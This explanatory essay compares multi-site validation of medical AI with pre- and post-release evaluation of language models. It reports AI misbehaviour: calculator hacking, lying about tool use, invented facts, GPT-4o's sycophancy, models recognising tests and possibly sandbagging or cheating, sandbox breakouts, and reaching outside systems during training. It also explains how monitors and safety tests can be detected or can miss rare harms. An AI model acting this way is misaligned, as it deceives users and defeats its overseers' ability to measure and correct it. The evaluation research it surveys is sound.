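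This score gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few of them decided the result. Simulation did much worse than the unchanged forecast on fabricated facts, but better by almost as much on lying about tools, where the unchanged forecast was off by a factor of three. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have scored better on average. A different list of behaviours could therefore have reversed the result, so it is weak evidence for either method.

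Simulation had a smaller error than the forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with three of the nine others. Williams and colleagues emphasise this because large changes matter most for a release decision. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecast of no change, which is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11 cases. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change, so they have to decide whether to believe a simulation that predicts a large rise. That is harder if the method often predicts changes that don't happen.

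The largest error was for calculator hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 incidents per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The history of the forecasts also weakens the case a little. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either the unchanged rates or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.64 and 0.13). The April forecasts at first clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and the p-value rose to 0.047. They say this result should not count as confirmation. They also corrected a transcription error that had favoured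 their method over the unchanged rates, and to their credit they published all of this.

### Finding a behaviour nobody was tracking

Discovering a new behaviour is a different task from forecasting a known one. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over these launches. Their automated audit found the behaviour in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. If OpenAI had run the audit before release, it would have found the behaviour then.

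This is a single success, achieved in hindsight, on a fairly common behaviour. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, so Williams and colleagues conclude that no new misalignment reached a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears ten times or more, and one success is little evidence for that.

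### Wrong environment or wrong traffic

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product properly. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these by running it on openings from its own conversations:

forecast / observed = (A / B) × (B / C)

A, the forecast, is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations. B is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations, and C is its observed rate. A / B measures the effect of the change in traffic, and B / C measures how well the simulation matches the product. If A is 30, B is 20 and C is 40, using the old traffic raises the forecast by a factor of 1.5, but the poor simulation halves it. The errors partly cancel, so the forecast is only 25% too low.

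The worst errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. The kidney model failed in much the same way, because its images had been processed differently from those in its training data.

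If the environment is the main problem, that's good news, because engineers can repair it more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. They can also check the environment before a release by running the current model through the simulation and comparing the results with its real rates to see which forecasts to distrust.

The choice of conversations also matters. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's system prompt updates may explain some of this. For GPT-5.4, the conversation openings came from 11 December to 31 January, and the researchers measured the outcomes from 12 to 26 March. They now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

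### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. If the new model ran the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the same result.

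In a test of realism, a GPT-5.4-based judge compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. When the simulation ran without these aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real sessions.

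The simulation may become less realistic when a new model works differently from the old one. The researchers acknowledge that the original session helps the simulator less when the two models take different steps. A much more capable agent would probably depart from the old session early, so the simulator would have to invent more of what followed.

### What outsiders can do

To see what an outside tester could do without the developer's private logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

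The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it would be a weak basis for challenging a developer's forecast.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and some kinds of deception are hard to identify without it. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

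WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because its users were talking to ChatGPT. Another company could check this by comparing WildChat forecasts with its own post-release rates. That would also reduce the reliance on OpenAI, which designed the method, supplied the private data and graded the replies with its own model. A proper replication needs another developer's traffic, or at least an outside team with access to OpenAI's. Outsiders have tested one related claim, that regenerated conversations carry no traces of the model that wrote the original, and their less favourable result appears below.

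### Conversations that were never sampled

The ChatGPT study excluded Enterprise accounts, the API (through which other companies build products), Codex, OpenAI employees, Temporary Chats and conversations with file attachments. It also excluded everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, while conversations with attachments were left out because of a technical limitation.

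Together these exclusions remove many of the contexts that differ most from an ordinary chat. The sample leaves out lawyers who upload a lease and customers of a start-up whose product uses the API with its own system prompt. People may also choose Temporary Chats for subjects they don't want stored, and those subjects could produce different kinds of misbehaviour.

In medical terms, the main study is a temporal validation, since it forecasts results at the same site, ChatGPT, a few months later. That is useful to OpenAI, which will release its next model into the same product. But the study covers only one product, so it can't support a claim about products in general with more than one context, however many conversations it samples.

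New abilities are a more basic problem. If a developer lets a model make payments for the first time, no past conversation will show how people use that ability. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. A developer could release the ability to a small group first and use their conversations as the openings for a wider simulation. Early users are often unusual, though, so this would only reduce the problem.

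### Whether a model can recognise a test

Replaying real conversations may also help with evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate replies in real use, in simulated deployment and in traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or any reasoning about oversight.

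| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as for real use. The other two rates in simulation were within 2.6 times their real values. Traditional tests were easy to detect because of features such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

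This experiment used the easiest version of the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model reads replies written by its predecessor, and the change of style might hint that it is being tested. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring. Simulation on GPT-5.2's conversations predicted that GPT-5.4's reasoning would mention being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 2.2.

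*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) looked at such traces more closely. It builds on the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness, by Needham and colleagues (2025), who collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to classify each as a test or real use. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

Li and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They chose the most effective questions for each model separately, because a question that works well with one model may work badly with another. They also examined how much the classification depended on which model had written the transcript. They tested 12 models as judges on 746 transcripts and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

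These AUCs are well below the value of about 0.97 implied by the detector's figures in OpenAI's experiment. The mix of transcripts probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues drew their real conversations from public sources and included many coding sessions, which may look more like tests than a typical ChatGPT conversation does. Measured evaluation awareness therefore depends on which real conversations are used for comparison, as well as on the model and the test.

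Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the judges found real coding sessions. Every judge found transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Li and colleagues then removed up to nine messages from the end of a transcript and had the judging model regenerate them, extending a technique that Williams and two colleagues had proposed in 2025. The original writer still had an effect, however many messages the judge regenerated.

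A regenerated conversation still contains traces of the older model. These traces matter most when a developer replays another company's conversations, as an outside tester might with WildChat, and less in OpenAI's forecasts, where both models come from the same family. Their presence doesn't show that a model reading the conversation will behave differently.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

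Recognising a test is similar to identifying the hospital from an X-ray, which Zech and colleagues' network did almost perfectly. In both cases, the input contains information about its source as well as the problem to solve. But the researchers needed a separate experiment, in which they varied the pneumonia rates, to show that a pneumonia model used the hospital as a shortcut.

Likewise, a detector that identifies 99% of tests shows only that the information needed to identify them is present. Li and colleagues consider their measurement an upper limit because they think a model that can't identify a test when asked probably won't do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model's written reasoning gives a lower limit, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

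Researchers can alter a model's internal activity to test whether recognising an evaluation changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies that strengthened or suppressed the activity associated with evaluation awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed. This method is much closer to Zech and colleagues' experiment than a detection score is, although the alteration may have other effects too. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of the leading commercial models usually don't have.

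A hospital shortcut in an X-ray model raises the score at the development sites, but a model's recognition that it is being tested can push the score in either direction. The model may behave better because it is being observed, or worse because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately do badly or find a way to cheat. A developer who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

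Simulated deployment avoids many of the obvious cues that reveal a test, but ordinary traffic contains few of the situations that alignment tests are built to create, such as an agent with an easy way out of its sandbox, so developers will still need staged tests for those. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is as a test alongside its result. If Anthropic did this for its sandbox scenarios, readers could see how often Mythos 5.2 could identify them as tests and how often it broke out.

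## Monitoring after release

OpenAI learned that its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low only because it kept measuring after GPT-5.4's release. Even a correct forecast goes out of date as people, equipment and uses change. Medical researchers disagree about how much weight to give to later checks, and some would replace traditional external validation with them.

### Local checks or external validation

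In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues called for "recurring local validation". Each hospital would test a model on its own past records, run it silently on current patients and tune it if necessary before switching it on. The hospital would repeat the test for as long as it used the model. The idea comes from the software industry, where engineers routinely monitor and retrain models in use.

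One complaint about external validation is that researchers choose datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where doctors will use the model. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, for example, found that almost 80% of the studies with an external validation used some version of MIMIC, which comes from a single American hospital. A model that performs well on MIMIC may still be untested at almost every hospital that might buy it.

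Youssef and colleagues also doubt that some models should generalize. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital may use inputs about how the hospital delivers care, such as when staff order tests. If it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output, which an outside dataset can't show.

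A longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023), goes further and suggests that external validation may not be necessary. It also answers the objection that a hospital without its own data could rely on a test in a similar population. Nobody has a validated measure of similarity, it argues, and two hospitals with similar patients can have very different equipment and procedures.

External validation matters because it can show what a single hospital can't learn alone. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes an independent test of the Framingham score, a risk calculator that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended at the time. The test found that the score's predicted risks were systematically wrong and that using it at the treatment thresholds then in use brought no net benefit, so this one study could warn every doctor who used the score.

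Small hospitals would also struggle to test models precisely. Zech and colleagues had only 39 pneumonia cases from Indiana. If a model caught 35 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 97%. A hospital with that many cases a year would need several years to notice a moderate decline in sensitivity. *Developing clinical prediction models* says that a model is more likely to work in a new setting if it has already worked in many varied ones.

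The two sides disagree less than the word "replaced" suggests. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond its original setting, but also says that researchers must repeat it as populations and care change. For example, EuroSCORE, a 1999 model of deaths after heart surgery, consistently overestimated mortality on data from 2001 to 2011, and its calibration got worse over time. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* even accepts that a model may not need an immediate external validation if its developers had a large, representative dataset and tested the model properly.

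*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a sensible compromise, which is to match the validation to the intended use. A model for one hospital needs local and silent tests there, and a model for many hospitals also needs external validation. *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) similarly treats recurring local validation as an option for hospitals that have local data and labels. In practice there is little external validation to replace, since Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that under 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include it.

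Youssef and colleagues object only to treating someone else's test as a substitute for a local one. Nothing in this dispute supports releasing a model first and testing it later.

### One model for millions of users

Frequent updates strengthen the argument for local validation. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and a test of one version is only indirect evidence about the next. The imaginary law firm in Ontario had its lawyers review 400 memos to validate its assistant. If it repeated the whole study for five updates a year, its lawyers would have to review 2,000 memos. The firm could instead stay on a fixed version, if the developer offers one, and retest only when it changes versions.

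Most users can't validate a model locally the way a hospital can. A hospital has records, staff who can judge them and the power to leave a model switched off, whereas someone who opens a chat app has no test set and usually no say in when the underlying model changes. So the developer has to do most of the monitoring, and local validation is an additional check by organisations with enough at stake to pay for it.

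The case for external validation is also stronger for general-purpose AI than for medical models. Hospitals install a model one by one, so the rest can learn from a bad result at the first. A developer can send an update to all its users within a day or two, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. When all users change models together, no one can learn from earlier users' problems. Developers can get an early warning by releasing an update in stages.

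### How to monitor a release

Prospective monitoring means deciding before release which results would be bad enough to act on. For each behaviour, the developer writes down the rate it expects, perhaps from a simulated deployment, the rate that would trigger action, and what that action would be. It then releases the model to a small share of users, samples and labels their conversations, compares the observed rates with the triggers, and either expands the release or stops.

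Suppose a developer expects 1% of replies to contain an invented source. It releases the model to 1% of its users first and checks 2,000 of the replies they receive each day, so it expects to find about 20 with invented sources. It plans to stop the release if it finds 32 or more on any day. The count would reach 32 by chance on fewer than one day in 100 if the true rate were 1%, and on about nine days in ten if it were 2%.

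If the developer tracked 20 behaviours with equally sensitive triggers, a false alarm would occur on about one day in seven. Staff who see that many false alarms will start to ignore the alarms. The developer could set stricter triggers, or label a second sample after each alarm before deciding what to do.

The developer should choose the first users of the new version at random, rather than from volunteers, and keep labelling replies from people on the old version. The rate of each label can change because of school exams or a news story, so a change that affects both groups equally probably didn't come from the new model.

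Rare behaviours need a different kind of sample. At 10 incidents per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 2,000 would usually contain none. The developer can run an automated grader over all the replies and have people check some from both piles, those it flagged and those it passed:

rate = (share flagged × share of flagged replies that are bad) + (share passed × share of passed replies that are bad)

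For example, suppose the grader flags 10,000 of a million replies. People check 500 of these and find that 200 are bad, which suggests 4,000 bad replies among all those flagged. They also check 2,000 of the 990,000 that the grader passed and find two bad ones, which suggests another 990. The estimated total is 4,990, or about 0.5% of all replies. But finding two in 2,000 is compatible with anything from about 120 to 3,600 missed replies, so most of the uncertainty comes from the replies the grader passed, and developers who check only flagged replies won't see it.

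The trigger also needs a person responsible for it. If the action is "investigate", a team under pressure to launch can investigate while the release continues. A rule that returns everyone to the old version unless a named person outside the launch team objects is harder to ignore.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how a seriously sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025, even though OpenAI had evaluations, expert testers, a small user trial and monitoring in place. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

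The evaluations before launch, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users on the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

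OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a new training reward and as part of the A/B test. It believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, though each change had looked beneficial on its own. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a measure of approval, so the A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked.

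The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Monitoring therefore caught the fault within days, but it was one that users could easily see. A small rise in bad financial advice would probably have taken much longer to find. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but the A/B test was already a kind of small release, and its results were misleading. A longer test would have helped only if someone had also been measuring sycophancy.

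OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to try early testing by volunteers in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but they don't include a preset rate of problems that would lead OpenAI to withdraw an update.

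Testers' unease is also hard to judge as a warning sign, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt that a model was slightly off and it turned out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. A developer could find out by having testers record their doubts before every launch and comparing them later with what users experienced.

### What practitioners told NIST

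Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list of monitoring problems in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They report over 250 attendees, although their figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. Attendees included staff from federal agencies, model developers, companies that deploy models, outside evaluators and academics.

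Rao and colleagues sorted the comments and papers into six kinds of monitoring. The last column gives one difficulty for each.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting a decline in performance |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many machines |
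| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how people and the system influence each other |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

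Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while the reverse was true for security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human factors. The trials with patients and novices also support this interpretation.

Other problems affect every kind of monitoring. Practitioners have no trusted standards for methods or tools, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. Attendees also wanted baselines for normal performance and agreed thresholds for when a deviation should prompt a review. The procedure above needs both, so its simplest steps are apparently not yet routine.

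The report catalogues what practitioners find difficult but does not test any remedy. The number of comments on a topic may also have little to do with how much harm it causes. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before much of the recent growth in the use of agents.

### Where monitoring breaks down

Developers can label only the conversations they are allowed to read. In medical or therapy apps, the conversations most worth checking may also be the most private. One solution is to have software summarise groups of conversations without showing anyone the originals, as Anthropic does with its tool Clio. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary broad enough to protect individuals can hide a fault that affects only a few people.

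The developer cannot see many of the ways its model is used. When another company builds a product through the API, the developer may see requests and replies but not what the user did next, and contracts with business customers may stop it from sharing what it does see. It usually depends on the other company to monitor the product and report problems. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer may see nothing. Someone can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and as one attendee put it, open-weight models are "impossible to retract".

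The developer also can't set an expected rate for a use that nobody has listed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Regularly searching real conversations for unfamiliar behaviour would catch some unlisted uses, but only in products whose conversations the developer can read.

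Version changes make a measured rate hard to interpret. A developer may alter the model, the system prompt, the tools and the automated grader in the same month, and any of these changes can move the rate. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night, replies from Monday reflected both the update and the new prompt. The developer should log which versions of the model, prompt and tools produced each reply, and which grader scored it. It should also run a fixed set of old replies through every new grader, so that it can tell a stricter grader from a worse model.

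When doctors successfully act on a model's warnings, the model can seem less accurate than it is. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. Only 20 flagged patients develop sepsis, so the share of correct flags appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, though the model has not changed. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, it could learn to assign lower risks to patients like those whose sepsis was prevented.

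A silent trial avoids this, but a hospital can't hide the warnings again for long once it believes they help. Recording which patients doctors treated, and when, allows a partial correction. Chatbot developers have a similar problem with safeguards. If a filter blocks most dangerous replies, the rate of harmful conversations will be low even if the model often writes such replies. Developers are better placed than the hospital, though, because they can run the model without the filter on stored requests and grade the replies privately.

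The most common difficulty is that the correct answer arrives late or never. The Dutch hospitals could count deaths 30 days after a heart-valve procedure, but a lawyer may not discover that a memo missed a case until the other side cites it months later, and someone who got bad advice about a headache may never tell the company that gave it. Survey respondents are also a poor sample because, as one workshop attendee warned, often only unhappy people reply. Human graders can fill in some missing answers, but they see only the conversation and have to guess what happened afterwards.

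### Warning signs without correct answers

A monitor that could detect probable errors without knowing the right answers would solve much of this problem. In medical imaging, a popular candidate is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. If a model reports an enlarged heart but the map highlights the corner of the image, a doctor might reasonably distrust the result.

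Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two neural networks of different designs on X-rays from the NIH hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an image showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

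For each heat map, they calculated how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

If the chest covers 50% of an image and contains 80% of the heat, enrichment is 1.6. If the heat is spread evenly over the whole image, enrichment is 1. The researchers compared enrichment with a simpler warning sign, the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the cut-off for flagging a finding.

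The table gives AUCs for telling correct flags from wrong ones with the more conventional of the two networks.

| Test site | Confidence | Heat-map enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |

Confidence was a modest but usable sign of error at every site. Enrichment was useless at NIH and Stanford and somewhat informative in Hanoi. To test whether combining the two would help, the researchers fitted an error detector at NIH with and without enrichment. Adding enrichment made almost no difference at NIH and made the detector worse in Hanoi.

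This happened because the relationship between heat-map concentration and errors had reversed. At NIH, among flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated heat maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct. Much of the reversal probably came from case mix, because the networks flagged different findings at the two sites, and findings differ in where their evidence usually appears. Within individual findings, enrichment was nearly useless at both sites. A monitor that applies one rule to all findings can therefore fail just because the mix of cases has changed.

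The study covers two image classifiers and only one way of summarising a heat map. Chapagai and colleagues also didn't test whether radiologists could do better by looking at the maps themselves. Even so, confidence was clearly the better filter in this study. Of the Hanoi flags, 56.6% were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

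A few labelled cases from the new hospital would have been more useful than any heat map. The same network, with cut-offs tuned at NIH, detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well (AUC 0.83), so a new cut-off could have caught many of the missed cases. Epic's sepsis model needed different cut-offs at different hospitals for a similar reason.

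Developers of general-purpose models rely on many signs of this kind, such as users' ratings, repeated questions, abandoned conversations and the model's expressions of doubt. The meaning of any of these signs could also change between contexts or model versions, as seems to have happened with users' approval of GPT-4o.

Such signs are best used to decide which conversations people should label. Average enrichment shifted between hospitals for many findings, so a monitor could have detected a change, but not whether the decisions had become less reliable. If abandoned conversations suddenly double among Portuguese speakers, the developer should label a few hundred of their conversations before concluding that the model has got worse. It should also label some from groups where every sign looks normal, because an unreliable sign does the most harm there.

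### Before release and after it

A model can affect the world before its release, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. In 2026, the leading laboratories' own reports described models that had reached real outside systems during testing or training. A developer therefore has to monitor what a model does, and be able to stop it, from the time it can first use tools.

The law mostly sets duties that apply after release. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to monitor performance throughout a system's life and report serious incidents to national authorities, once that part of the law applies. Serious incidents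 include deaths, serious damage to health and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a report comes too late to prevent the harm that triggers it. A rise in sycophancy would probably not count unless someone could connect it to such a harm.

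## Rare and severe failures

Developers can't wait for monitoring to find the first case of the most severe harms, so most of the evidence has to come from tests before release. The comparison with hospitals, maps and camera traps is weakest here, because multi-site studies measure common errors on tasks where the right answer is known. Epic's sepsis model, for example, missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan, which was obvious to anyone who checked. Much of the testing of frontier models concerns harms that are rare, severe or deliberately caused, such as a model helping someone make a nerve agent or copying itself to an outside server.

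### What a clean sample can rule out

If a model fails at rate p and n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding the p that makes this chance 5% gives the rule of three:

95% upper bound on the failure rate, after no failures in n trials ≈ 3 / n

Suppose a model fails severely in one conversation in 10 million, and its developer checks a random sample of 1 million. The sample has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure. If it contains none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. For a product with a billion conversations a month, the developer could rule out only totals above about 3,000 failures a month, though the true number is 100. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that, with over a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

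Showing that a model fails in at most one in 10 million conversations would take 30 million conversations without a failure. A model that fails at exactly that rate would get through them all only one time in 20. The calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches half, the bound doubles to one in 5 million.

The prediction interval for a new context doesn't help either. If eight contexts produce no failures, the standard deviation of the observed failure rates is zero, so the interval has no width, even if the true rates differ a thousandfold.

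### What a red-team result supports

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for inferring from a test that a model will be safe in deployment. The test needs enough trials to distinguish an important difference from chance. Its inputs must represent those the model will meet in use. A pass must reflect something broader than having learned to refuse the tested prompts. Multi-site validation mostly concerns representative inputs, but for rare harms even running enough trials is difficult.

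Kaur calculated the chance that each of eight public test sets, with 250 to 2,100 items each, would detect a safer model. If a new model cuts the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 14.9% to 59.3% across the sets. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Putting a limit on one model's rate of harmful replies is easier than comparing the rates of two models. The table gives the chance that a model passes a test without a harmful reply.

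| True rate of harmful replies | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses such figures to argue against people who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, and the argument is convincing for common harms. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to produce no harmful responses to 520 prompts as a model with a rate of 1%. But a model with a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one with a rate of 0.1%, so the result barely helps to tell them apart.

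These calculations use assumed harm rates and treat the prompts as independent, but real test sets contain many variations on the same template. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Kaur also compared two of the benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some of this difference is expected because harmful requests share a theme, while ordinary queries cover many topics.

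Kaur notes that the distance shows only that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, because the collection samples ordinary use. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. The comparison that matters for deliberate misuse is with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

### Oversampling risky cases

A tester can look where failures are more likely and then correct for having done so. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are about dangerous chemistry, and that all of the one-in-10-million failures occur among them. Within that group, the failure rate is one in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 such conversations should contain about ten failures, and multiplying by the group's share of traffic recovers the overall rate:

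(10 / 100,000) × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million

The developer would have to filter about 100 million conversations to find that many, but would need to test only 100,000.

This works only if the failures are where the tester expects them. If just as many occur in conversations about cooking, the true rate is double the estimate, and the tester could not tell from the sample. Checking the other 99.9% of traffic is again subject to the rule of three, because a million conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a rate of 3 per million there.

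Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to a model's replies. A model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. The researchers altered each model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled replies from the altered version, and calculated:

estimated rate = average of h × (probability of the reply under the real model / its probability under the altered one)

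Here h is 1 if a judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real model replies harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in ten. About 50 of 500 replies from the altered model would then be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of replies from the real model would probably contain no harmful ones.

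The researchers tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when given one attempt at each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when given 10,000 attempts. Across their experiments, reweighting matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Reweighting requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge, and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the real one.

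Angell and colleagues estimate the rate of harmful replies to a single prompt, and small changes in wording can change that rate greatly. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 innocent rewordings. The worst rewording exaggerates the typical effect, and 10,000 direct samples can't confirm a figure as low as one in a million. Even so, turning such estimates into a rate for deployment would require knowing how users phrase their requests.

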